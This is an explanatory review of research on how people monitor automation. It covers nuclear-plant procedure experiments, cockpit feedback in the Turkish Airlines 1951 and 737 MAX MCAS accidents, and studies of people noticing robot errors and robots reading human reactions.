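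The same presentation covers an earlier experiment with automated procedures in a simulator run by the French electricity company EDF. Automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The test is weak because the reported statistics suggest a very small sample and participants did not have to use the procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so it is unclear how much professional experience they had.

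In a 2009 experiment, automation started a simulated plant from cold and brought it to 50% of reactor power, while operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched test scores, video recordings and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They identified 17 probable cases, had experts analyse them and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the level of automation was high throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the same operators would have done better with less of it.

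Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six simulator scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the labels by counting automatic devices and adding up how long they were active, but they could get almost any classification depending on the formula they used. Several airlines defined fixed levels of cockpit automation for their pilots, then dropped them because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that do not form a single scale. These problems are a good reason not to rank whole plants or aircraft by degree of automation, but they do not affect a comparison between versions of one procedure system in which each version does more than the last.

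### Why the results may differ

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment with eight crews had not tested how people respond when the automation itself fails. The stuck valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system kept working. Working automation that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve. A proper test would make the procedure system shut down or recommend a wrong step. This objection matters a great deal for whether people notice a machine's own errors, but less to a plant owner, who needs operators to cope with broken valves as well as broken software.

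Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators after each scenario to judge how important various plant readings had been. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew may also have worked out what had happened by the end of the scenario, even if they were confused earlier. The improvement in situation awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation kept the operators better informed during the failure.

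Another difficulty is that a valve stuck in every scenario, for every crew. According to NASA training slides on the lumberjack effect, automation does the most harm the first time it fails. A crew that has already dealt with one stuck valve is likely to watch for another, which could hide any difference between the conditions.

Eight crews are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. If more automation delayed crews by 15 seconds on average, and the delay varied between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a standard comparison of two conditions with eight crews would miss the effect about three times in four. Small samples also weaken the meta-analysis, because it treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. An experiment too small to detect an effect was therefore counted as having found none.

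Finally, Wickens and colleagues said that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether automation helped in normal conditions and hurt in abnormal ones. But Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier table of results lists a zero for routine performance in what seems to be the same experiment. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and stood by their conclusions. They suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

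Both sets of results could be right if professional crews have protections that students lack. A licensed operator knows the plant well enough to take over a procedure from the automation, which a student has only learned to do that morning. In a crew of three, two other people may also notice what one misses. However, participants in the EDF experiment worked alone and showed no loss either, so teamwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless that experiment was too small to detect a loss.

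Competing demands on attention may matter as well. The nuclear crews concentrated on the procedure, whereas the people who missed so many errors in the flight-simulator experiments had two manual tasks to do at the same time. In the meta-analysis, neither expertise nor competing tasks explained the variation among the 18 experiments, but only three of those used experts on a realistic simulation, so it is still unclear whether either factor makes the difference.

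To settle the question, researchers would need many licensed crews, other tasks competing for the crews' attention, and a procedure system that works well for a long time before it gives a wrong instruction. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) proposes experiments that would go part of the way. They would test individual operators on failures in how automated systems work together, such as two systems acting against each other.

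### Displays that reveal what the automation is doing

If people lose track of a plant because a machine is doing the work, better displays might help. Skraaning and Jamieson tested this in three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, 2019). In two of them, the displays showed the activity of small automatic devices throughout the plant, which hold a temperature or pressure steady, block dangerous actions, or switch groups of components on or off in a set order. Crews performed better with these displays. In the third experiment, the automation carried out entire procedures and its own displays showed what it was doing, but crews did not perform better with them.

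The displays for small devices may have helped because these devices can act without any obvious sign. In Bainbridge's example of a controller that hides a leak by pumping harder, showing how hard the pump was working would reveal the problem while the water level still looked normal. A display for an automated procedure may add less, since a trained crew already knows the steps and can see many of their effects on the plant. This explanation is speculative because the experiments differed in both the automation and the displays. The third may have failed because its display was poorly designed rather than because automated procedures are harder to make transparent.

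Research on more independent systems has also produced mixed results. In Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, a leading approach from military research, the system shows its goals, its reasons and the results it expects. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed the experiments on this approach and found that task performance improved as predicted in some cases but not others. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also interpreted the approach differently, so displays meant to offer the same level of transparency contained different information.

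More encouragingly, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting people choose how much information to see brought no further improvement over a fixed setting. Designers therefore can't assume that operators will pick the most helpful display, and need to test whether a particular display helps people catch particular errors.

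### Endsley's automation conundrum

In 2017, Mica Endsley, whose work shaped the modern concept of situation awareness, described the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over when necessary.

This claim combines two kinds of improvement, greater reliability and more automation. The flight-simulator experiments support the part about reliability, at least for people who are busy with other tasks. The 18 experiments support the part about the amount of automation, especially for taking over by hand after a complete breakdown. The nuclear experiments, and the two experiments in the meta-analysis in which situation awareness rose, are evidence against a strict version of the claim, in which every increase in automation makes people less able to intervene.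 But the nuclear experiments had too few crews, and too few errors by the automation itself, to refute the claim that more automation usually makes intervention harder.

Automation can improve situation awareness because an operator who no longer has to work through each step of a procedure has more time to watch the rest of the plant. The benefit disappears if the operator spends that time on something else or the employer fills it with other duties. This could realistically happen in nuclear power, where, Skraaning and colleagues report, the industry sees automation as a way to reduce operating and maintenance costs. If a plant automates its procedures and then cuts the crew from three people to two, the remaining operators may have no more time to watch for problems than before, and one fewer colleague to notice what they miss.

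## Two Boeing 737 faults and what the cockpit showed the pilots

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made a general case for this kind of feedback three decades before the nuclear experiments with more revealing displays. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he agreed that people who supervise a machine often notice trouble too late, but he blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation.

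One of Norman's examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman argues that if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead, the first officer would also have kept the aircraft straight, but would probably have mentioned that it needed more and more correction. The captain would not have been flying in either case, so Norman attributes the dive to the autopilot's failure to report the growing correction.

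Norman's thought experiment has a talkative colleague, but he also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. He takes this as further evidence that people need feedback from whoever is flying, human or machine.

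His claim can be tested against three Boeing 737 crashes between 2009 and 2019. In each, an automatic function acted on false readings from one sensor, although the aircraft had a second sensor of the same kind.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying, the captain was instructing him, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

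The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing radio signals off it. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter and switched to the right only if the left marked its own reading as faulty. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the left altimeter read −8 feet during the approach and marked the reading as valid, and the investigators never found out why.

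The autothrottle normally reduces the engines to idle just before touchdown, when the radio height is below 27 feet and several other conditions are met. The pilots' main displays then show the word "RETARD". Because the radio height read −8 feet and the flaps were partly extended, the autothrottle went into this mode while the aircraft was actually at 2,000 feet.

| Local time | Height | What the pilots could see or hear | What they were doing |
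|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15–10:23 | Descending to 2,000 ft | Repeated landing-gear warnings, with −8 ft on the captain's display | The captain says "radio altimeter" |
| About 10:24:15 | 2,000 ft | "RETARD" appears and the throttle levers move to idle | Starting a steep descent |
| 10:24:36 | Above 1,300 ft | "RETARD" is still showing | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure and the captain confirms it |
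| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | The levers stay at idle, though more thrust is normally needed soon | Extending the flaps fully |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | The speed drops below the selected 144 knots | Reading the landing checklist |
| 10:25:38 | Just above 500 ft | The frame around the speed turns amber and flashes; the nose is rising | Finishing the checklist |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | The control columns shake to warn of a stall | The first officer pushes the throttles forward |

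The crew noticed the altimeter fault but missed the error it caused. Two of them mentioned the altimeter more than a minute before the stall warning, but they had no way of knowing that it affected the engines, because their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter. The documentation suggested that the right altimeter mattered when the right autopilot was in use, as it was that day. A guide for use before take-off warned against using the autothrottle for landing with a broken altimeter, but the crew had no reason to consult it because no one had reported a defect.

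The approach also made the error look normal. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the usual descent path. The crew needed to lose height and speed to get down to it, so for about 75 seconds the autothrottle's error of idling the engines had the effect they wanted. After that, the sign of trouble was that the throttles did not move forward when they should have. The Board considered this kind of missing change very hard to notice.

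The word "RETARD" was the only early sign that the autothrottle would stop holding the selected speed, and it gave no reason for the mode change. Research cited by the Board shows that pilots don't actively look at these mode messages. Calling out mode changes makes people more aware of them. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to do this, but some only checked the display silently. The cockpit recording contains no such calls.

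### The last 24 seconds

From 10:25:23 until the stall warning, the speed was below the selected value and falling, and both pilots' displays showed it the whole time. The Board could not say for certain why nobody reacted, but it found that all three people in the cockpit were busy. The two pilots were working through the checklist and spent nine seconds trying to arm the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft after landing. A green light and an amber warning light had come on together because the two altimeters disagreed. The safety pilot was telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing.

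The display's design may also have contributed. Older aircraft had a round speed dial, and a pilot could tell from the needle's angle that the speed was wrong. On the newer display, speed is a number on a vertical strip, which takes longer to read and interpret. When the captain called out "500 feet", he may have read the height from the right side of his display while the left side showed about 125 knots at the same eye level.

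When the stall warning came, the crew still had enough time to recover. The first officer pushed the throttles forward within a second, but he probably let go when the captain took control. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the throttles back to idle. Someone disconnected it almost at once, but seven seconds passed before anyone moved the throttles forward again. By then the wings had stalled, and at about 350 feet the plane was too low to recover.

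The airline also had a rule that could have saved the flight even if no one understood the fault. In poor visibility, pilots had to abandon an approach if the aircraft was not settled by 1,000 feet. At that height the flaps were not fully extended, the thrust was too low, the speed was too high and the checklist was unfinished. Research from the 1990s found that crews often judged for themselves whether they could still land instead of following such rules.

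Other crews handled the same kind of fault safely. It had occurred on this aircraft on each of the two previous days, and the pilots switched off the autothrottle and landed. The Board later learned of four similar incidents that also ended safely. In those four, the aircraft was already on the normal descent path, where a crew would not expect the engines to go to idle. The same feedback may therefore be enough for a crew to notice an error that contradicts what they expect. But there are only a few cases, and some of the crews may have been more alert because they had heard about the crash.

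Boeing had discussed two such incidents in 2004. After simulator tests and a statistical analysis, it decided they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. Its information was also incomplete, since flight data showed several times as many altimeter faults as pilots had reported. The crews on the two previous days hadn't filed reports because they couldn't reproduce the problem on the ground and it didn't recur on their return flights.

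### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it gets too large the wing stalls. To improve handling, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call adjusting the stabiliser "trimming".

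*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the original version of MCAS worked. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down if either of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold. The pilot could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS did it again if the reading was still high five seconds later. A sensor stuck on a high value could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly, even if the other sensor was correct.

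Before the first crash, pilots knew little or nothing about MCAS, because neither Boeing's manuals nor the training for pilots moving from the older 737 explained it. Boeing expected them to recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, whatever its cause, and to use an existing procedure called "runaway stabilizer". Pilots following it turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and trim by hand with a wheel.

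But MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently rather than continuously. The movement stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, as if the pilot had solved the problem, and then began again. The 737 also had an older automatic function that trimmed during manual flight, so a turning trim wheel did not necessarily mean that anything was wrong.

### One aircraft, two crews

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake and kept shaking for the rest of the flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser began to trim the nose down, and they countered it several times before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately,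 so he turned it off again and the crew finished the flight with manual trim.

The captain turned the motor off and on again to test which system was causing the trouble. He could learn that something was moving the stabiliser, and that these switches stopped it, without knowing that MCAS existed. The crew also had help from a third pilot who, Indonesian investigators later reported, was travelling in the cockpit.

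After landing, the captain told an engineer about disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings and about a warning light for differential pressure in the control system. The NTSB's account of what he reported does not mention the trimming. An engineer with only this information would have reason to check the instruments but not to suspect that the next crew might have to counteract the stabiliser.

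The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610, and got the same false reading and many of the same warnings. The crew countered the first nose-down movements and kept the flaps extended for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act. They then retracted the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

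Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on faulty angle-of-attack readings. It described the repeated nose-down trimming and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, MCAS trimmed the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 down twice. The crew discussed the switches soon afterwards, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. The data also show two brief electric trim inputs just over half a minute before impact, which suggests that the trim motor was on again. MCAS then trimmed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

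The Ethiopian crew seem to have recognised the problem and found the recommended remedy. Of the five steps a watcher must complete, they had the most trouble with the last, acting in time and well enough to regain control.

### Many alerts from one sensor

Other aircraft systems also used the angle-of-attack readings, so one bad sensor set off several warnings. The warnings appeared on all three flights, and the Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert.

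| What the pilots noticed | What it usually suggests | Why it was misleading or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The captain's control column shakes | The aircraft is close to a stall | The reading behind the warning was false |
| "IAS DISAGREE" | The two airspeed readings differ | It does not identify the bad sensor |
| "ALT DISAGREE" | The two altitude readings differ | It does not identify the bad sensor either |
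| The trim wheel turns and the controls get heavier | The stabiliser is moving | It does not show which function is moving it |

The first warning was particularly unhelpful because the usual response to an approaching stall is to lower the nose, and the real danger was that MCAS was pushing it down. The other signs pointed to different checklists. The crew that landed safely worked through three of them, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and only the runaway stabiliser checklist stopped MCAS.

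Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, but the tests moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a bad sensor. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and noticed the nose drop, all of which pointed to the stabiliser. They did not have to pick out these signs while the control column shook and alerts came on about speed and altitude.

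Partly because of these tests, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and correct it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. It rated the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four categories. Such ratings determine how strict a system's safety requirements are, so optimism about the pilots could lead to weaker safeguards. This goes beyond the leftover tasks Bainbridge described, because the designers relied on pilots to make up for a weakness in the automation itself.

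The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing assumed. FAA guidance had allowed these assumptions, so the NTSB also asked for a review of other passenger aircraft and better methods for predicting what pilots would do. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

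The NTSB saw a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. French investigators found that a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked speed sensors or find the right procedure. The NTSB therefore recommended cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when many alerts appear together.

### How well Norman's explanation fits

The MAX crews had plenty of warnings but little useful information about the cause. Norman criticised systems in which each instrument sounds its own buzzer at its own threshold. Instead of more alarms, he wanted machines to keep people informed as a good colleague would. A colleague in the MAX cockpit might have said, "The left angle-of-attack sensor disagrees with the right one, and the automatic trim is using the left." That could have led a crew to the cutout switches before the forces on the controls became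 too great.

Flight 1951 is harder for him to explain. During the first 75 seconds, it would probably have helped to have a message saying that the altimeters disagreed and that the autothrottle was preparing to land while the aircraft was at 2,000 feet. The crew already knew about the altimeter, so the useful part would have been the information about the autothrottle. But in the last 24 seconds, they only had to see that the aircraft was too slow, and the display in front of them showed this.

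Norman had come across the same difficulty in a 1987 incident, when the autopilot of an airliner with a fuel leak compensated for the growing imbalance by turning the pilots' control wheel. The crew could see the wheel move, but nobody paid attention to it until the flight engineer noticed an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a simulator. The flight engineer in the simulator also missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the incident report. Norman concluded that feedback can be available without being noticeable.

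This makes his thesis more plausible but also harder to disprove. Flight 1951 is strong evidence against the thesis if "feedback" means anything on a display. But if it means information that people actually notice, every missed signal counts as poor feedback and no accident could contradict the thesis. To avoid this, a researcher has to choose a display in advance and test whether crews catch more errors with it. For flight 1951, the researcher could test crews while they are busy with a checklist, comparing the flashing amber frame with a voice that says "airspeed low".

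In a later essay, Norman gave a different reason why automation that is "mostly there" is dangerous: supervisors learn to be complacent. Complacency would weaken the case for better displays, since people who have stopped checking won't see them. But the crew of flight 1951 showed little sign of it in the last seconds, when they were busy with other duties. On the MAX flights, the crews were fighting the controls and had no chance to be complacent.

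In both cases, a better remedy might have been for the automation to compare its two sensors before acting on one, since the second reading could have shown that something was wrong. This supports another part of Norman's argument, that automation often causes trouble because it isn't capable enough. However, comparing only two sensors doesn't show which is right when they disagree. The function usually has to switch itself off and leave the work to the pilot, who needs to know that it has done so.

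### Design changes after the accidents

A partial solution to the altimeter problem existed before the crash. From 2006, new 737s had software that allowed the autothrottle's landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had an autothrottle from another manufacturer and could not use this software. Regulators had not made the software compulsory even for aircraft that could use it, and the Dutch Safety Board's tests showed that it did not always prevent the error. After the accident, Boeing said it would look into a similar comparison for the older autothrottles. Although monitoring had already proved difficult, Boeing also reminded pilots to watch their instruments carefully, as AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports.

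Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with redesigned software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required a working alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree, new instructions for pilots, and simulator training that covers MCAS. Norman's thesis explains the alert and the sensor comparison, but the limits on how often and how far MCAS can act give the automation less power.

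Pilots can still face several alerts from one failure. In December 2022, the US Congress exempted two new versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, from a deadline for more modern alerting systems. In return, it required another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must add both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. As of October 2026, that deadline has not passed, so a MAX without them can still legally carry passengers.

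## People judging and following faulty robots

A pilot learns what an automatic system is doing mainly from instruments, but someone who works beside a robot can watch the machine itself. Many robot errors, such as dropping a box, are therefore easy to notice. People have more trouble noticing when a robot moves well but does the wrong thing, and those who notice an error sometimes keep following the robot anyway.

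### Clumsy movements and wrong goals

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 fee on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

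The first video showed a success, one of five errors, or one of those errors followed immediately by a success. The table gives the average change in the score between the bets before and after this video, leaving out the mixed versions:

| What the robot did | Type of error | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper and failed to pick it up | Movement | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze for 15 seconds | Freeze | −2.46 |
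| Put a marker pen in a mug | Wrong object and wrong place | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | Wrong object | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | Wrong object | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | None | +1.31 |

After the video, participants said whether the robot had moved the plastic bottle into the bin. Across all versions, 307 of 326 answers (94%) matched the researchers' label. Most of the disagreement came from the thermos video, which 42% of its viewers called a success even though the plastic bottle was still on the table.

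About 26 people saw that video and only 58% of them detected the error, so they gave roughly 11 of the 19 wrong answers. Everyone else was right about 97% of the time. The overall accuracy of 94% is therefore a poor guide to how well people detect this kind of error. The conditions were also favourable, since viewers had just read the task, had a financial stake in the result and had nothing else to watch.

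Anyone can see from the movement that a robot has botched a grasp when its gripper shoves a bottle aside, even without knowing what the robot was meant to do with the bottle. To catch the thermos error, a viewer has to compare the action with the instruction, and the movement gives them no reason to do so because a correct robot would move in the same way. The other clue is that the bottle stays on the table, but to notice it, a viewer has to see that something that should have happened didn't, as with the throttles that failed to move forward on flight 1951.

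Smooth movement alone does not hide an error, though. The robot handled the stapler and the marker just as neatly, but few people mistook those videos for successes. More people probably missed the error with the thermos because it looks like a bottle and ended up in the right place.

People who recognised a wrong-goal error also seemed to judge the robot less harshly for it. Of the 30 people who saw the botched grasp, 14 gave the robot's failure as a reason to bet against it next time, compared with 3 of the 30 who saw the stapler video. One viewer of the stapler video reasoned that the robot could clearly move things but might not pick the right item. Violette and colleagues suggest that people give partial credit for the part of the task that went well. The ranking of the five errors is tentative because the differences between them narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for strong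 evidence.

Some people noticed that something had gone wrong but misjudged what it was. When asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% of participants gave answers that did not match the researchers' label, mainly because they reported such difficulty when the robot had frozen or picked the wrong object. A technician who relied on these reports might waste time testing a working gripper when the problem was in the software that identifies objects.

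Because one kind of error is harder to notice than the other, people could look worse at monitoring as robots improve. Suppose that a robot makes eight botched grasps and two thermos-like errors in every 100 tasks, and that the person watching notices 95% of the first kind and 58% of the second. The overall detection rate is 88%. If engineers then eliminate the botched grasps, the rate falls to 58% because only the harder-to-notice errors remain. The person is as alert as before and misses fewer errors (about 0.8 per 100 tasks instead of 1.2).

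### Blaming a robot that works properly

People also report errors that never happened. Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, asked people to work as fast as they could to build a toy racing car with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot. Baxter handed over the parts and showed instructions on its screen, while a researcher triggered each step. For some participants, Baxter failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions for several steps, or did both. It then displayed an apology and corrected the mistake.

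The researchers analysed data from 18 people. Five who had worked with the sound robot said it had made at least one error, and one who had received wrong instructions from the faulty robot said it had made none. The reported statistics imply that 10 people had the sound robot and 8 the faulty one, so half of those with the sound robot reported errors that hadn't happened, and seven of the eight with the faulty robot noticed that something was wrong. The faulty robot's errors were easier to notice because it had apologised for them on the screen.

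The false alarms probably happened because the task was difficult. Half of the participants needed help with the car, and some said the instructions were hard to follow. Someone who gets stuck in a fast sequence of pictures cannot easily tell a wrong instruction from a correct one they have misread.

Sarkar and colleagues also asked directly whether Baxter had given wrong instructions, which may have made people more willing to report an error. The first calculator experiment had no such question, and hardly any students reported a suspicion.

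The faults had no significant effect on how trustworthy or competent people found Baxter. But with so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Most participants also had a background in science or engineering, and a third were in robotics, so they may have judged the robot differently from factory workers.

### Glances, laughter and other signs of noticing

Questionnaires depend on what people remember and are willing to say. To see how people respond as errors happen, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017), in *To Err Is Robot*, filmed 45 participants with NAO, a small humanoid robot. NAO interviewed them and then gave them tasks with LEGO bricks. For 21 of the participants, it made eight errors. Four broke the rules of conversation or polite behaviour, such as by interrupting the person or staying silent for 15 seconds. The other four were technical,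 such as repeating a word as if stuck or failing to grasp an object.

The researchers had usable video of 19 of these people, which gave them 152 error situations:

| What happened | Situations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person reacted towards the robot | 122 | 80% |
| The person did not react towards the robot | 19 | 13% |
| The person did not recognise an error | 11 | 7% |

Ten of the 11 unrecognised errors were 15-second silences. Seven of the 19 people were still busy with the bricks from the previous task and paid no attention to the silence. This fits the finding from flight simulators that people miss errors when they are busy with other work. A silence is also hard to recognise as an error because a robot that is working properly may have a reason to wait.

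People most often reacted by shifting their gaze, for instance from the bricks to the robot. Smiles and laughter were the next most common reactions. People also spoke, frowned, tilted their heads or stepped back. Technical errors drew more gaze shifts, facial expressions and movements than social errors did, but no more speech or laughter.

Someone who does not visibly react to a robot's errors may still have noticed them. Three participants showed no clear reaction on the video but mentioned the errors in an interview afterwards. People who do react do not necessarily mind the errors. Participants who met the error-prone robot liked it more than those who met the flawless one (4.30 against 3.93 on a five-point scale), and they did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. Mirnig and colleagues connect this to the pratfall effect, in which making a mistake can make a person more likeable.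 This is harmless with a small talking robot, but a factory worker who finds a robot's mistakes endearing may be slower to report them.

### Robots that read people's reactions

A robot may lack a sensor to detect that it has dropped a box. Engineers can program checks for errors they expect in a particular task, but these checks do not cover new tasks or unexpected errors. A person nearby can notice errors in both cases, so a robot with a camera could use that person's facial expressions to detect them.

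Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, built such an alarm for a robot arm. It works in three steps:

1. Software measures the strength of 17 facial muscle movements, such as a raised eyebrow, three times a second.
2. A small neural network estimates from each set of measurements whether the person is reacting to an error.
3. The program adds up the estimates from the last 3.67 seconds and signals an error if the total is high enough, so that a brief twitch does not set it off.

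To train the network, the researchers filmed 23 people who guided the arm through unpacking a box of pasta. The participants believed they were programming the arm, but its movements were fixed in advance. The arm unpacked the first box correctly and dropped the second. Those who reacted did so about half a second after the drop, on average.

The researchers left out four people with unusual reactions and tested the alarm on each of the other 19 in turn, using a network trained on the rest. The alarm caught every drop, with a typical delay of about three seconds, but also raised about six false alarms in every ten trials.

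Two of the people left out had reacted strongly even to normal movements, and the alarm went off wrongly twice per trial. The other two said they had seen the box fall, but their faces did not visibly change, so the alarm missed the error.

The alarm did less well with another five people, who watched the arm make different errors while sorting pipes. It missed 27% of the errors and typically took about six seconds to detect the others. It also confused reactions to errors with reactions to success, since someone may raise their eyebrows in relief when the robot finally gets something right. These figures are rough because there were only 15 errors in total.

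To deal with this ambiguity, the robot in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) also listens to what people say and asks them whether something is wrong. If a person's face or a remark suggests an error while the robot is moving or within three seconds of its last movement, it pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person reports a problem, the robot apologises and starts to correct it. If the person says all is well, the robot carries on and temporarily requires a stronger facial reaction before it asks again. The person can also report an error at any time.

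The researchers compared this system with one that relied entirely on people's reports, testing each with 14 people. Reading people's reactions cut the average delay in detecting an error from 11.2 to 9.0 seconds when they built a bench with the robot, and from 6.7 to 4.8 seconds when they told it how to pack boxes. Reactions triggered 38.5% of the detections in the first task and 53.8% in the second. People also reported errors sooner, perhaps because the robot's questions encouraged them to speak up.

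In both tasks, the new system detected 100% of the errors that people said they had noticed. The researchers excluded participants who said that the robot had made none. The result shows that the system is good at detecting errors that people have already noticed, but not that it catches every error the robot makes.

An error that nobody notices produces no reaction, so the share of errors the robot can learn about depends on three things:

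share detected = share noticed × share of those that people reveal × share of those that the system reads

Only 58% of people noticed the thermos error. If 87% of them showed that they had noticed, as people did when they recognised NAO's errors, and the alarm detected 73% of those reactions, as in the pipe-sorting test, the robot would be alerted to about 37% of such errors. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different robots and tasks. But even if everyone who noticed showed it and the alarm detected every reaction, the share could not exceed 58%.

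Such a system is most useful for errors that people notice but don't mention. One participant hadn't planned to report an error because they weren't sure the robot could fix it, and reported it only when the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong. A robot that asked at regular intervals might also make people look again and find errors they had missed, but Stiber and colleagues' robot asked only after detecting a possible reaction.

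### Showing people how a robot decides

A robot could also help people notice errors by showing what it is doing and why, much as Norman wanted automatic systems to do in the cockpit. If a screen beside the arm read "target: thermos", a viewer might be able to stop the arm before the thermos reached the bin. If the software had mistaken the thermos for the bottle, the screen would read "target: bottle" and be less helpful, because the viewer would have to notice that the label did not match the object.

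In 2017, Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson tested a live display of a robot's decisions. According to Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, their work showed that such a display helps people understand what a robot is doing. This understanding helps people notice errors but does not guarantee that they will. For example, an observer might learn from the display that a robot turned round because it detected an obstacle, but not check whether the obstacle exists.

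Hindemith and colleagues compared a live display with visual programming, in which people set up the robot's behaviour on a screen without writing code. In their online experiment, 81 people had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in a flat. The robot followed simple rules, such as starting to follow a person only if it could see them and had received the right command.

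The display showed these conditions in green when the robot had met them and in red when it had not, and highlighted the behaviour that was running. The people who programmed the robot filled in the conditions and actions themselves before they started to teach it. All participants first watched the same video about how the robot worked and took a multiple-choice test on it at the end.

| Group | People | Taught all three areas |
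|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 20 | 65% |
| Live display | 21 | 81% |
| Visual programming | 20 | 60% |
| Both | 20 | 60% |

People who had done the programming scored significantly higher on the test than those who had not, but they were no more successful with the robot. Many had trouble with the programming itself, and the two groups that did it included 14 of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot a single area. The live display made no measurable difference to the test scores, and only four more people reached the goal with it than with neither aid.

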